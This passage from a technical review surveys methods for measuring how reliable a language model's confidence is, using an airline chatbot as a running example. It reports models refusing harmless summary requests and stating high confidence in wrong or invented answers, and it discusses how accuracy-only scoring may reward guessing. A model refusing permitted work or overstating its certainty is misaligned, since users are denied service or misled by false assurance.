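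Long answers were harder. The simple probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on unfamiliar data, while sequence probability was at chance. Part of this drop came from the grading method. Most experiments used an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model graded the answers instead, the same probe's scores on unfamiliar data rose to between 0.08 and 0.14. Training the probe on the language model's grades as well brought a larger improvement.

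New probes trained on the unfamiliar datasets worked, so the activations still contained useful information about them, but the relationship between activations and correctness had changed. This is a reason for the airline to train a probe on its own graded messages, and a simple one may be enough. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) also found linear probes surprisingly hard to beat, even with few labels, and reported mixed results when probes trained on benchmarks were applied to open-ended questions.

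### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

A more thorough approach is to train the model as well as the probe. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open models, mostly small, and then examined what the models had learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. The researchers measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They trained a modified copy of the model, with a linear probe at its end, to predict that probability before answering.

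Before training, the confidence percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between the probe's predictions and accuracy was 0.73 on topics held out from training. The two figures therefore differ in how confidence was measured as well as in the stage of training.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's output, meaning how strongly it concentrated its probability on one option:

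consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, which is zero when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if another option is right.

On medical questions from held-out topics, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas a held-out medical topic could be a whole speciality, such as ophthalmology.

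To check that similarity was responsible, the researchers tested every trained model on all the datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training.

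Near its training data, a model seems to learn how often it is right on each kind of question, as an outside observer could. Elsewhere, its confidence depends on how consistently it gives the same answer, which is useful only when consistent answers tend to be right. Yax and colleagues conclude that errors made with high consistency may be impossible to detect from inside the model. This weakens the hope raised by Liang and colleagues' example, although one small model's activations may well contain a signal that this training didn't find.

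A predictor trained on graded questions about refunds and baggage could learn where the airline's model is confidently wrong on those topics. If the airline introduced a new loyalty scheme, the predictor would probably miss confident errors about it until employees had graded some replies on the subject. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not cover written replies or reasoning. The predictor is a trained copy of the model that can no longer answer questions, so the airline would have to run it alongside the original.

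### Long reasoning

When a model reasons at length before answering, the answer's tokens can have probabilities close to 100% because the model is only copying the conclusion it has already reached. Suppose a model answers "90 days" in 60% of its attempts at a question and "30 days" in the other 40%. The answer's tokens in a single reply may have a probability of 99%, although the model would give that answer at most 60% of the time.

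Averaging token probabilities over the whole reasoning doesn't help much, because routine words outnumber the step on which the answer depends. If every token in a 2,000-token text has a probability of 0.99, the text's length-normalised probability is 0.990. If one crucial token has a probability of 0.1 instead, the figure falls only to 0.989.

*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with eight models on four sets of mathematics problems. Three scores based on the whole text had average calibration errors between 33 and 42 percentage points. The errors were almost the same on a test where a model solved 82% of problems as on one where it solved 12%. A score that stays near 90% should have a much larger error on the harder test, unless the samples contained similar numbers of right and wrong answers. The errors may therefore be different on a firm's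 own mix of questions.

Li and colleagues' alternative ignores most of the probabilities. It runs a second model on the same reasoning and counts the tokens where the two models' predictions differ strongly. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. The resulting scores had an average calibration error of 13 points. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the count rose, so the count also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues had to set the threshold for a strong difference separately for each model family, and they tested the method only on mathematics.

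Question-only probes lose accuracy too, because much of what decides the answer happens after the question is read. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 87% at low to 92% at high, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe's AUROC rose from 0.67 at medium to 0.76 at high.

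One remedy is to update the confidence estimate while the model works. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe that, after each reasoning step, updates its estimate of whether the final answer will be correct. Its estimates were well calibrated on problems held out from training, even without later adjustment. A system with such a probe could stop an attempt that was going badly, though it would already have used compute on part of the reasoning.

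### When the provider hides the numbers

Probes need access to activations, so in practice either the firm runs an open model itself or the developer provides the score. Token probabilities are easier to share, but Xie and colleagues warn that some commercial interfaces don't provide them. Their own software retrieved only the 20 most probable tokens and gave "Yes" or "No" a probability of zero if it wasn't among them.

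The airline could estimate P(True) without token probabilities by asking the yes-or-no question many times and counting the replies. This works for middling values, but it works poorly for a model like Qwen3-4B, where the useful differences are between values close to 100%. Distinguishing a 99.9% chance of "Yes" from a 99.99% chance would take thousands of calls for every customer message.

Li and colleagues' count can also be used on a closed model. Two open models read the text it produced, and software counts the tokens where they disagree. Combining this count with DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence reduced average calibration error from between 32 and 40 points to between 14 and 16. The method assumes that disagreement between two other models reflects the reliability of the one that wrote the text. It also needs the model's reasoning, so it can't be used in this form with a provider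 that shows only the final answer.

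## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

Even when a provider hides token probabilities and activations, the airline can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase in its reply. This works through any chat interface and takes only a few extra tokens, and *Not One Belief* (2026) calls it the cheapest measure in deployed systems. But the model generates its stated confidence the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

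### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence number together, and the model might reply "90 days, 95%". The airline can also ask for the answer first and the confidence number in a second step. In top-k elicitation, the model gives several answers with a probability for each, such as 60% for 90 days, 30% for 30 days and 10% for 60 days. The software keeps the answer with the highest stated probability, along with that number.

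If the possible answers are fixed, the model can give a probability for every option. These probabilities should add up to 1 but don't always, so researchers divide each one by the total, as Xie and colleagues did with label probabilities.

Developers have to convert phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain" into numbers. They can choose the values by hand, for example 70% for "probably", or calculate them from graded replies. If 200 of the airline's replies contain "I believe" and 150 of them are right, the phrase gets a value of 75%. These values help only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, the audit of a phone and laptop model described earlier, tested a score based on hedging in the model's reasoning. The score had an AUROC of 0.54 on trivia and 0.59 on school mathematics, and it added no information beyond the length of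 the response.

### Where the number might come from

One explanation, which *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues for, is that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The rival explanation is that a model has internal signals of uncertainty, like those that probes detect, and can put them into words.

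If style were the whole explanation, stated confidence would depend much more on the model than on the question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports this pattern in a case study of six models that tried to identify a teenager's writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 6, and Claude Fable 5's averaged 68 with a standard deviation of 7. Claude's confidence was slightly higher when its answer was right, but it accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in correctness (a correlation of 0.12). Gemini's confidence was slightly higher when its answer was wrong. In the conversations in *Not One Belief*, changes in stated confidence came mostly from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and followed the number of turns rather than the evidence.

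A model's style of expressing confidence can't explain every result. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for only 18.1% of its answers, but 76.2% of those were right. They made up about four-fifths of all its correct answers, so its confidence carried a lot of information about individual texts.

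That doesn't prove that the model can inspect its own uncertainty. Some texts are probably easier to attribute than others, and an outside observer might be able to tell which ones from the text alone. In the trivia experiments described earlier, an assessor that read only the questions predicted success slightly better than the probes did.

A model's stated confidence may also reflect a real internal state without measuring the chance that the answer is right. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence tracked a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Similarly, the predictors that Yax and colleagues trained mostly tracked consistency on unfamiliar questions.

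### Fifteen models and a calibrated guess

In ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), models state their confidence in each multiple-choice answer as a number from 0 to 100. The benchmark has 200 private questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that can't be known without direct access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times.

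Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse (higher) than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting, 0.121 at high and 0.141 at low. The other models were GPT-5 Mini and Nano, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.5 and 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

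A model that answers most questions correctly can easily beat the baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have had a Brier score of 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual stated confidence improved on that by 0.040. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, which is 0.103 better than the 0.208 that a constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored. According to the paper, two models beat the volunteer's Brier score, but their lead was only 0.002 and there was only one volunteer.

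The scoring is also lenient on refusals, most of which concerned copyright on the book questions. When a model gave no usable answer, the researchers recorded a random answer with 25% confidence. A model that refused therefore got the baseline score on average, while one that answered with false confidence did worse.

Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, and its accuracy rose with its stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models also tended to state 25% but guessed right more often than that, which may have been because the wrong options were less plausible than the question writer intended.

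### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option. Across all six sets, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

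Models can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have also found in people and call the hard-easy effect. It can occur without a general bias towards high confidence. For example, a model that always states 75% confidence but gets 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right is 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 25 points overconfident on the hard ones. A milder form appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions.

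Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables provide the actual probability for any guess. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, which had wide margins, the models tended to be underconfident.

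The researchers also calculated how fast each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell in step with the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence didn't respond to difficulty. The table shows seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Average confidence | Actual probability | Calibration error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
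| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| OpenAI o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |

The last four are reasoning models. They and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average calibration error of 0.037. The six chat models, which also included DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.150. Claude Haiku 3 gave nearly the same confidence whether the margin was one year or twenty.

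LifeEval is a favourable test for reasoning models because they can work out the answer from what they know about human lifespans. The airline, however, needs the model to recognise its own mistakes. The logic puzzles are a closer test of that, and the models were overconfident on them.

### Scoring confidence by its consequences

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) scores stated confidence by what would happen if someone acted on it. The user sends an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the airline considers a wrong answer 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, its threshold is 0.95, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. Sending an answer with a 95% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0, the same as withholding it.

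The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages these points over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence s goes out at every threshold up to s, so if it is right, it earns s. If it is wrong, it earns

∫₀ˢ −t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

A right answer stated with confidence s scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s), which is −0.81 at a confidence of 80%, −2.05 at 95% and −5.91 at 99.9%. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). As with the Brier score, this is highest when s = p, so a model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

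The 1,000 answers used earlier to compare metrics have a BAS of 0.27, which would rise to 0.37 after perfect recalibration. If the model had stated 99.9% instead of 95% for its top group, its AUROC would stay the same and its ECE would rise only from 0.16 to 0.19, but its BAS would fall to −0.17. The airline would then do better on average by withholding every reply, which scores zero. This average gives every threshold equal weight, so the result for its own threshold is more useful to an airline that knows its own costs.

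Wu and colleagues tested 12 models: DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, GPT-oss-120B, Grok-3 and Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, and three sizes of Mistral. All have newer successors or competitors. The table gives the range across models on MedQA (medical multiple choice), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and AIME (competition mathematics).

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | BAS |
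|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 75% to 92% | 2.6 to 14.2 points | 0.39 to 0.76 |
| SimpleQA | 9% to 33% | 49.0 to 84.2 points | −3.86 to −0.48 |
| AIME | 5% to 85% | 5.9 to 84.7 points | −6.52 to 0.57 |

The good medical results are due in large part to high accuracy. GPT-4o answered 91.3% of the MedQA questions correctly and had a BAS of 0.70, the same score it would have received by stating 91.3% confidence on every question. On SimpleQA, every model scored worse than a system that never answers. On AIME, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06, while GPT-oss-120B got 75% right and scored 0.57.

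Wu and colleagues also compared ways of asking five of the models for their confidence on SimpleQA questions. Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities gave every model its best BAS, though all five scores stayed negative. Llama 3.3's rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o mini's from −3.86 to −0.42, with little change in accuracy or in how well the confidence ranked answers. Asking the model to rate its answer in a separate step helped some models but slightly hurt Grok-3 Mini.

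The researchers then recalibrated the confidence scores on a set of graded answers. This cut the five models' calibration errors from 61–89 points to 1.5–6 points and brought their BAS close to zero. Llama 3.3 scored 0.024, but assigning every answer a confidence of 19.4%, the model's accuracy, would have scored about 0.020. Recalibration corrected the false confidence but didn't give users a good way to tell which answers were correct.

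### Numbers that carry no information

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* tests the version of Apple's on-device model, with roughly 3 billion parameters, that outside app developers can use. On factual questions, the model's confidence averaged 98.8% with a calibration error of 70 points, so fewer than a third of its answers were right. Its confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.471. Three open models of similar size did little better, with AUROCs of 0.47 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.50 for Ministral-3B and 0.52 for Llama-3.2-3B. This suggests that small models in general have this weakness, though Apple's had the largest calibration error.

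The audit also included 110 questions with a false premise, such as asking about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model answered 69% of them with at least 80% confidence, compared with 7% to 26% for the other three models. It also refused 18% of harmless requests for summaries, while the others refused none. An app that relied on this model's refusals or stated confidence to catch errors would have blocked harmless requests and let invented answers through.

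Larger models can have the same problem on unfamiliar tasks. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and their accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever confidence they stated. Human experts were also right about 20% of the time overall, but they were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated hard to predict without running the experiment and about 80% of the time on those they rated easy. A laboratory could therefore have used the experts' ratings, but not the models' stated confidence, to decide which predictions to trust.

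### Medical images

Good calibration on written medical questions doesn't carry over to medical scans. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested image-reading models on brain MRI scans. The models' average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 82% to 97%, and high-confidence errors made up 33% to 46% of all answered items. The most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong. A comparison within one model family suggested that medical training made a model better at detecting tumours without making its confidence more reliable.

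*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) introduced a test of diagnosis from medical images. The same laboratory, at Ashoka University, has since released a second version but has not yet published its full paper. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, RadLE 2.0 tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Both the models and the radiologists rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know" for zero points. A high-confidence diagnosis earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong.

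The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower, although it was the most accurate model and almost matched the radiologists' accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing over cases it was likely to get wrong. Open models and specialised medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

This scoring rule penalises bad guesses, but it may not reward good calibration. If a right answer gains and a wrong answer loses points in proportion to the stated confidence c, the expected score is proportional to c(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right then does best by stating the highest confidence, and one with a 40% chance does best by declining to answer. The score would measure how well a model chooses when to answer, but not whether its "3 out of 4" and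 "4 out of 4" answers differ in accuracy.

### Whether newer models do better

Larger and newer models generally scored better on ConfidenceBench, but the model with the worst score, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than most of the others. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models at judging whether a text was faithful to its source. The newer models' judgments matched their stated confidence better, at least with prompts that the researchers had designed for the purpose.

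Results for late-2026 models vary by developer. When asked to name a text's author, Claude models were underconfident and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was greatly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested agents on question answering, found that Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers at least 90% confidence. The table shows average confidence and accuracy in these two studies.

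| Model | Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming an author | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Naming an author | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (answers given 90% or more) | Question answering, clean version | 98.5% | 82.9% |

The errors can be much larger on problems at the edge of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average confidence beforehand was 61.7%, but it succeeded on only 10.3%. Some of this gap comes from the selection, since picking problems with high estimates favours those the model has overrated. Even so, giving every conjecture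 a 10.3% chance would have produced a better Brier score (0.092) than the model's own estimates did (0.351).

On MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text and images, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident on average. The gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 59.6 points. More confident answers still tended to be right more often, so the paper proposes using stated confidence only to sort answers into groups, then grading a sample from each group. The airline could estimate the accuracy of its "95%" replies this way without assuming that 95% of them are correct.

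### What training rewards

Many tests of language models give points only for correct answers, so a random guess on a four-option question scores a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess, because developers train and select them to do well on such tests.

The arithmetic is sound, and the results of RadLE 2.0 fit it. The research team told The Decoder that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. This shows that the models guessed when they should have abstained, but not that accuracy-only tests were the cause. The explanation also accounts better for guessing than for stating 99% confidence in a guess. A test that ignores confidence gives a right answer the same mark whether the model states 30% or 99%, so it doesn't directly reward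 the higher number. Something else in training would have to raise the stated confidence, perhaps people's preference for replies that sound sure. Anthropic's Claude models are evaluated on many of the same tests and were still underconfident at naming authors, which shows that overconfidence isn't inevitable.

If rewards helped to cause the problem, different rewards might reduce it. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence during reinforcement learning and subtracted a Brier penalty from its reward:

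reward = y − (s − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence. If the model is right 70% of the time, it gets an average reward of 0.40 by stating 100% and 0.49, the maximum, by stating 70%. If the stated confidence equals the model's probability p of being right, the average reward is p², so the model still gains by being right more often. Damani and colleagues reported that training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. A 2026 position paper, *Position*, cites their work as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration.

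Earlier research also suggests that models can learn to state their confidence accurately. *Not One Belief* recounts that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Such training may not work on unfamiliar questions, where the predictors trained by Yax and colleagues fell short.

*Position* proposes a more detailed training target. The model would state its chance of success before answering a question, then attempt the question many times, and a scoring rule such as Brier's would compare the stated chance with the outcomes. If the model got a question right in 6 of 10 attempts, the best number to state would be 60%, which a single attempt could not show. The model can't measure its own success rate, so the developer would need the correct answer to every training question.

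## Agreement between repeated answers, and how the methods compare

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot how long she has to apply for a bereavement fare. The airline can ask the model the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree, instead of asking it how sure it is. If the answers give different deadlines, at least some of them are wrong. This check works through any chat interface and doesn't require an answer key.

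Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with the one the system would send. If six of ten replies give 90 days, three give 30 and one gives 60, "90 days" gets a confidence of 60%. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 to improve answers to reasoning problems. In their method, the model solves a problem several times and the system keeps the most common result. The airline has to sample at a temperature above zero, or the replies will be nearly identical whether they are right or wrong.

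Counting matching answers works well when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. With free text, the software first has to recognise when different wordings mean the same thing.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published it in *Nature* the following year. The algorithm has four steps:

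1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A separate model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and divide by the total. If the provider hides token probabilities, use each group's share of the sampled answers instead.
4. Calculate the entropy of the resulting shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

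H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

The ten replies about the deadline form groups with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten replies had the same meaning and would reach its maximum of 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

When token probabilities are available, the software weights the answers by probability instead of counting them. Suppose a sample contains two wordings of "90 days", with sequence probabilities of 20% and 10%, and one reply of "30 days" with 10%. The two groups then total 30% and 10%. Dividing each by the combined 40% gives 75% and 25%, for an entropy of 0.56.

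Self-consistency depends only on the share of answers that match the chosen one, while entropy also reflects how the others are spread. If the four replies that didn't say 90 days had all differed from each other, self-consistency would still be 60%, but entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23. However, entropy is a single score for the whole question, so the airline would get 0.90 whether it sent the majority's "90 days" or the single "60 days".

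The second step can also separate answers that don't conflict. "You have 90 days and can apply online" entails "You have 90 days", but the reverse isn't true, so the two replies go into different groups.

Later methods use a finer measure of agreement. Deg averages the probability of entailment over all pairs of replies and subtracts the result from 1. If entailment is certain within each group and absent between groups, the ten replies, in groups of six, three and one, score 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54. SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence of the system's intended reply against the other samples. This suits long replies because it can flag a single doubtful sentence among sound ones.

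Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 11 such methods on three sets of open-ended questions with four models. Semantic entropy ranked tenth with an average AUROC of 0.761, only slightly behind the best method, SelfCheckGPT, at 0.783. Methods that tested for entailment generally did better than those that compared numerical representations of the answers. Wang and Zhang suggest that two answers can have similar representations even when they conflict on a date or quantity, as in "within 30 days" and "within 90 days".

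### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so an outdated deadline that appears in all ten replies has a semantic entropy of 0, as does a correct answer repeated just as consistently. According to Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect "arbitrary and incorrect answers", which they call confabulations. The method wasn't designed to catch errors that the model repeats every time, because they aren't arbitrary in this sense.

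These repeated errors limit how well any agreement score can perform. Suppose a model always repeats 60% of its wrong answers and all of its right ones. The repeated errors then tie with the right answers, and AUROC counts each tie as half. Even if the score ranks every other error below the right answers, its AUROC can't exceed 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Taking more samples doesn't raise this ceiling, because it only measures the same agreement more precisely. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested larger samples on trivia questions with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Increasing the sample from 5 answers to 20 raised each model's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.06.

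Agreement also did badly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.53 for it, compared with 0.77 on trivia. On a multiple-choice version, Wang and Zhang measured an AUROC of 0.69 for semantic entropy. The models may have learned some misconceptions and repeated them every time, which would explain these results. But many of the open-ended TruthfulQA questions have several valid answers, which can also make agreement scores misleading. If a customer asks how to change a flight, for example, one reply may describe the website and another the phone line, and both can be right.

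### Comparing different models

A wrong answer that one model always gives may stand out beside the answers of other models. Hamidieh and colleagues, a team led from MIT, calculate two quantities:

own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of the comparison models

Their recommended score is the total, which they describe as the model's own disagreement plus the gap between the two quantities. The model's own disagreement cancels out of that sum, so the score measures how much the model's answers differ from those of other models.

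Suppose the airline's model outputs 30 days every time, so its own disagreement is 0. If one comparison model always gives 90 days and another always gives 60, total disagreement is 1. If one of them also gives 30 days, the total falls to 0.5. If both do, the total is 0 and the error goes undetected.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of ten tests, and another language model graded the answers. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models for six of the tests.

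| Test | Wrong answers per 100 | Own disagreement | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 5 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 6 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 26 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

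Average AUROC rose on every test. The gains on CoQA and translation are uncertain because each model made only three to nine errors there. HotpotQA gives better evidence, with 29 to 42 errors per model. The method also helped where it was most needed, among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement. In that group, the gap between total disagreement and the model's disagreement with itself was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

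The improvement looks smaller when measured as the percentage of answers that are right. If each model declined the 20% of HotpotQA questions with the worst scores, 66.2% of the remaining answers were right when the scores measured disagreement among its own answers, and 69.2% when it used the total. On trivia, the figures were 69.0% and 70.2%.

Comparing models works best when they agree on right answers and give different wrong ones. Across the tests, the gap was a better guide to errors where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). Where they get different questions right, a correct answer can look unreliable because the other models are wrong. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. On trivia, however, comparison with weaker models of 7 to 9 billion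 parameters raised AUROC even for Qwen2.5-32B.

Different models may also have learned the same misconceptions, because developers train on much of the same text. The small gain on TruthfulQA is consistent with this. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can make disagreement too low, but their measures of overlap count how often models are right on the same questions and don't measure how often they give the same wrong answer. The improvement was smaller overall when they used slightly altered copies of one model instead of models from different developers.

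The airline would have to give every comparison model its policy documents, since none of them would otherwise have its refund rules. If those documents contained an outdated deadline, all the models would probably repeat it. Cross-model comparison is therefore better at catching one model's recall errors than mistakes in a shared source.

### How the methods compare

Wang and Zhang also ran the broadest recent comparison of methods that need only a model's text. They tested 24 of them on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of four tests. Methods based on repeated answers used five samples. The table gives averages over the four models and the three open-ended tests: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA. The number of calls includes the one that produces the reply.

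| Method | Calls to the model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 1 | 0.722 | 23.5 points |
| Probabilities for rival answers (VPD), asked once | 1 | 0.771 | 14.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 | 15.6 |
| Deg | 6 | 0.782 | 13.5 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over five samples | 5 | 0.808 | 12.1 |
| VPD, averaged over five samples | 5 | 0.825 | 8.6 |
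| DiNCo | 6 | 0.817 | 12.7 |
| SteerConf | several | 0.826 | 16.2 |
| Panel of agents (Collab) | at least 10 | 0.787 | 16.1 |

VPD, short for verbalized probability distribution, extends the top-k prompt described earlier. The model lists several possible answers and an option for "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. When the researchers asked the model once, VPD did slightly better than semantic entropy on both measures with a sixth of the calls. When they asked five times and averaged the probabilities for answers with the same meaning, VPD had the lowest average calibration error of all the methods.

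DiNCo and SteerConf combine stated confidence with agreement. When the model's confidence in an answer and its alternatives adds up to more than 100%, DiNCo divides the confidence in the answer by that total. Suppose the model, asked about each deadline separately, gives 90% confidence to 90 days, 60% to 30 days and 30% to 60 days. The total is 180%, so the confidence in 90 days falls to 50%. DiNCo then averages this with the share of samples that agree with the answer. If that share is 60%, the final score is 55%.

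SteerConf asks the question several times, with instructions that push the model to be more or less confident. It then multiplies three numbers:

confidence = μ × 1/(1 + σ/μ) × share of the most common answer

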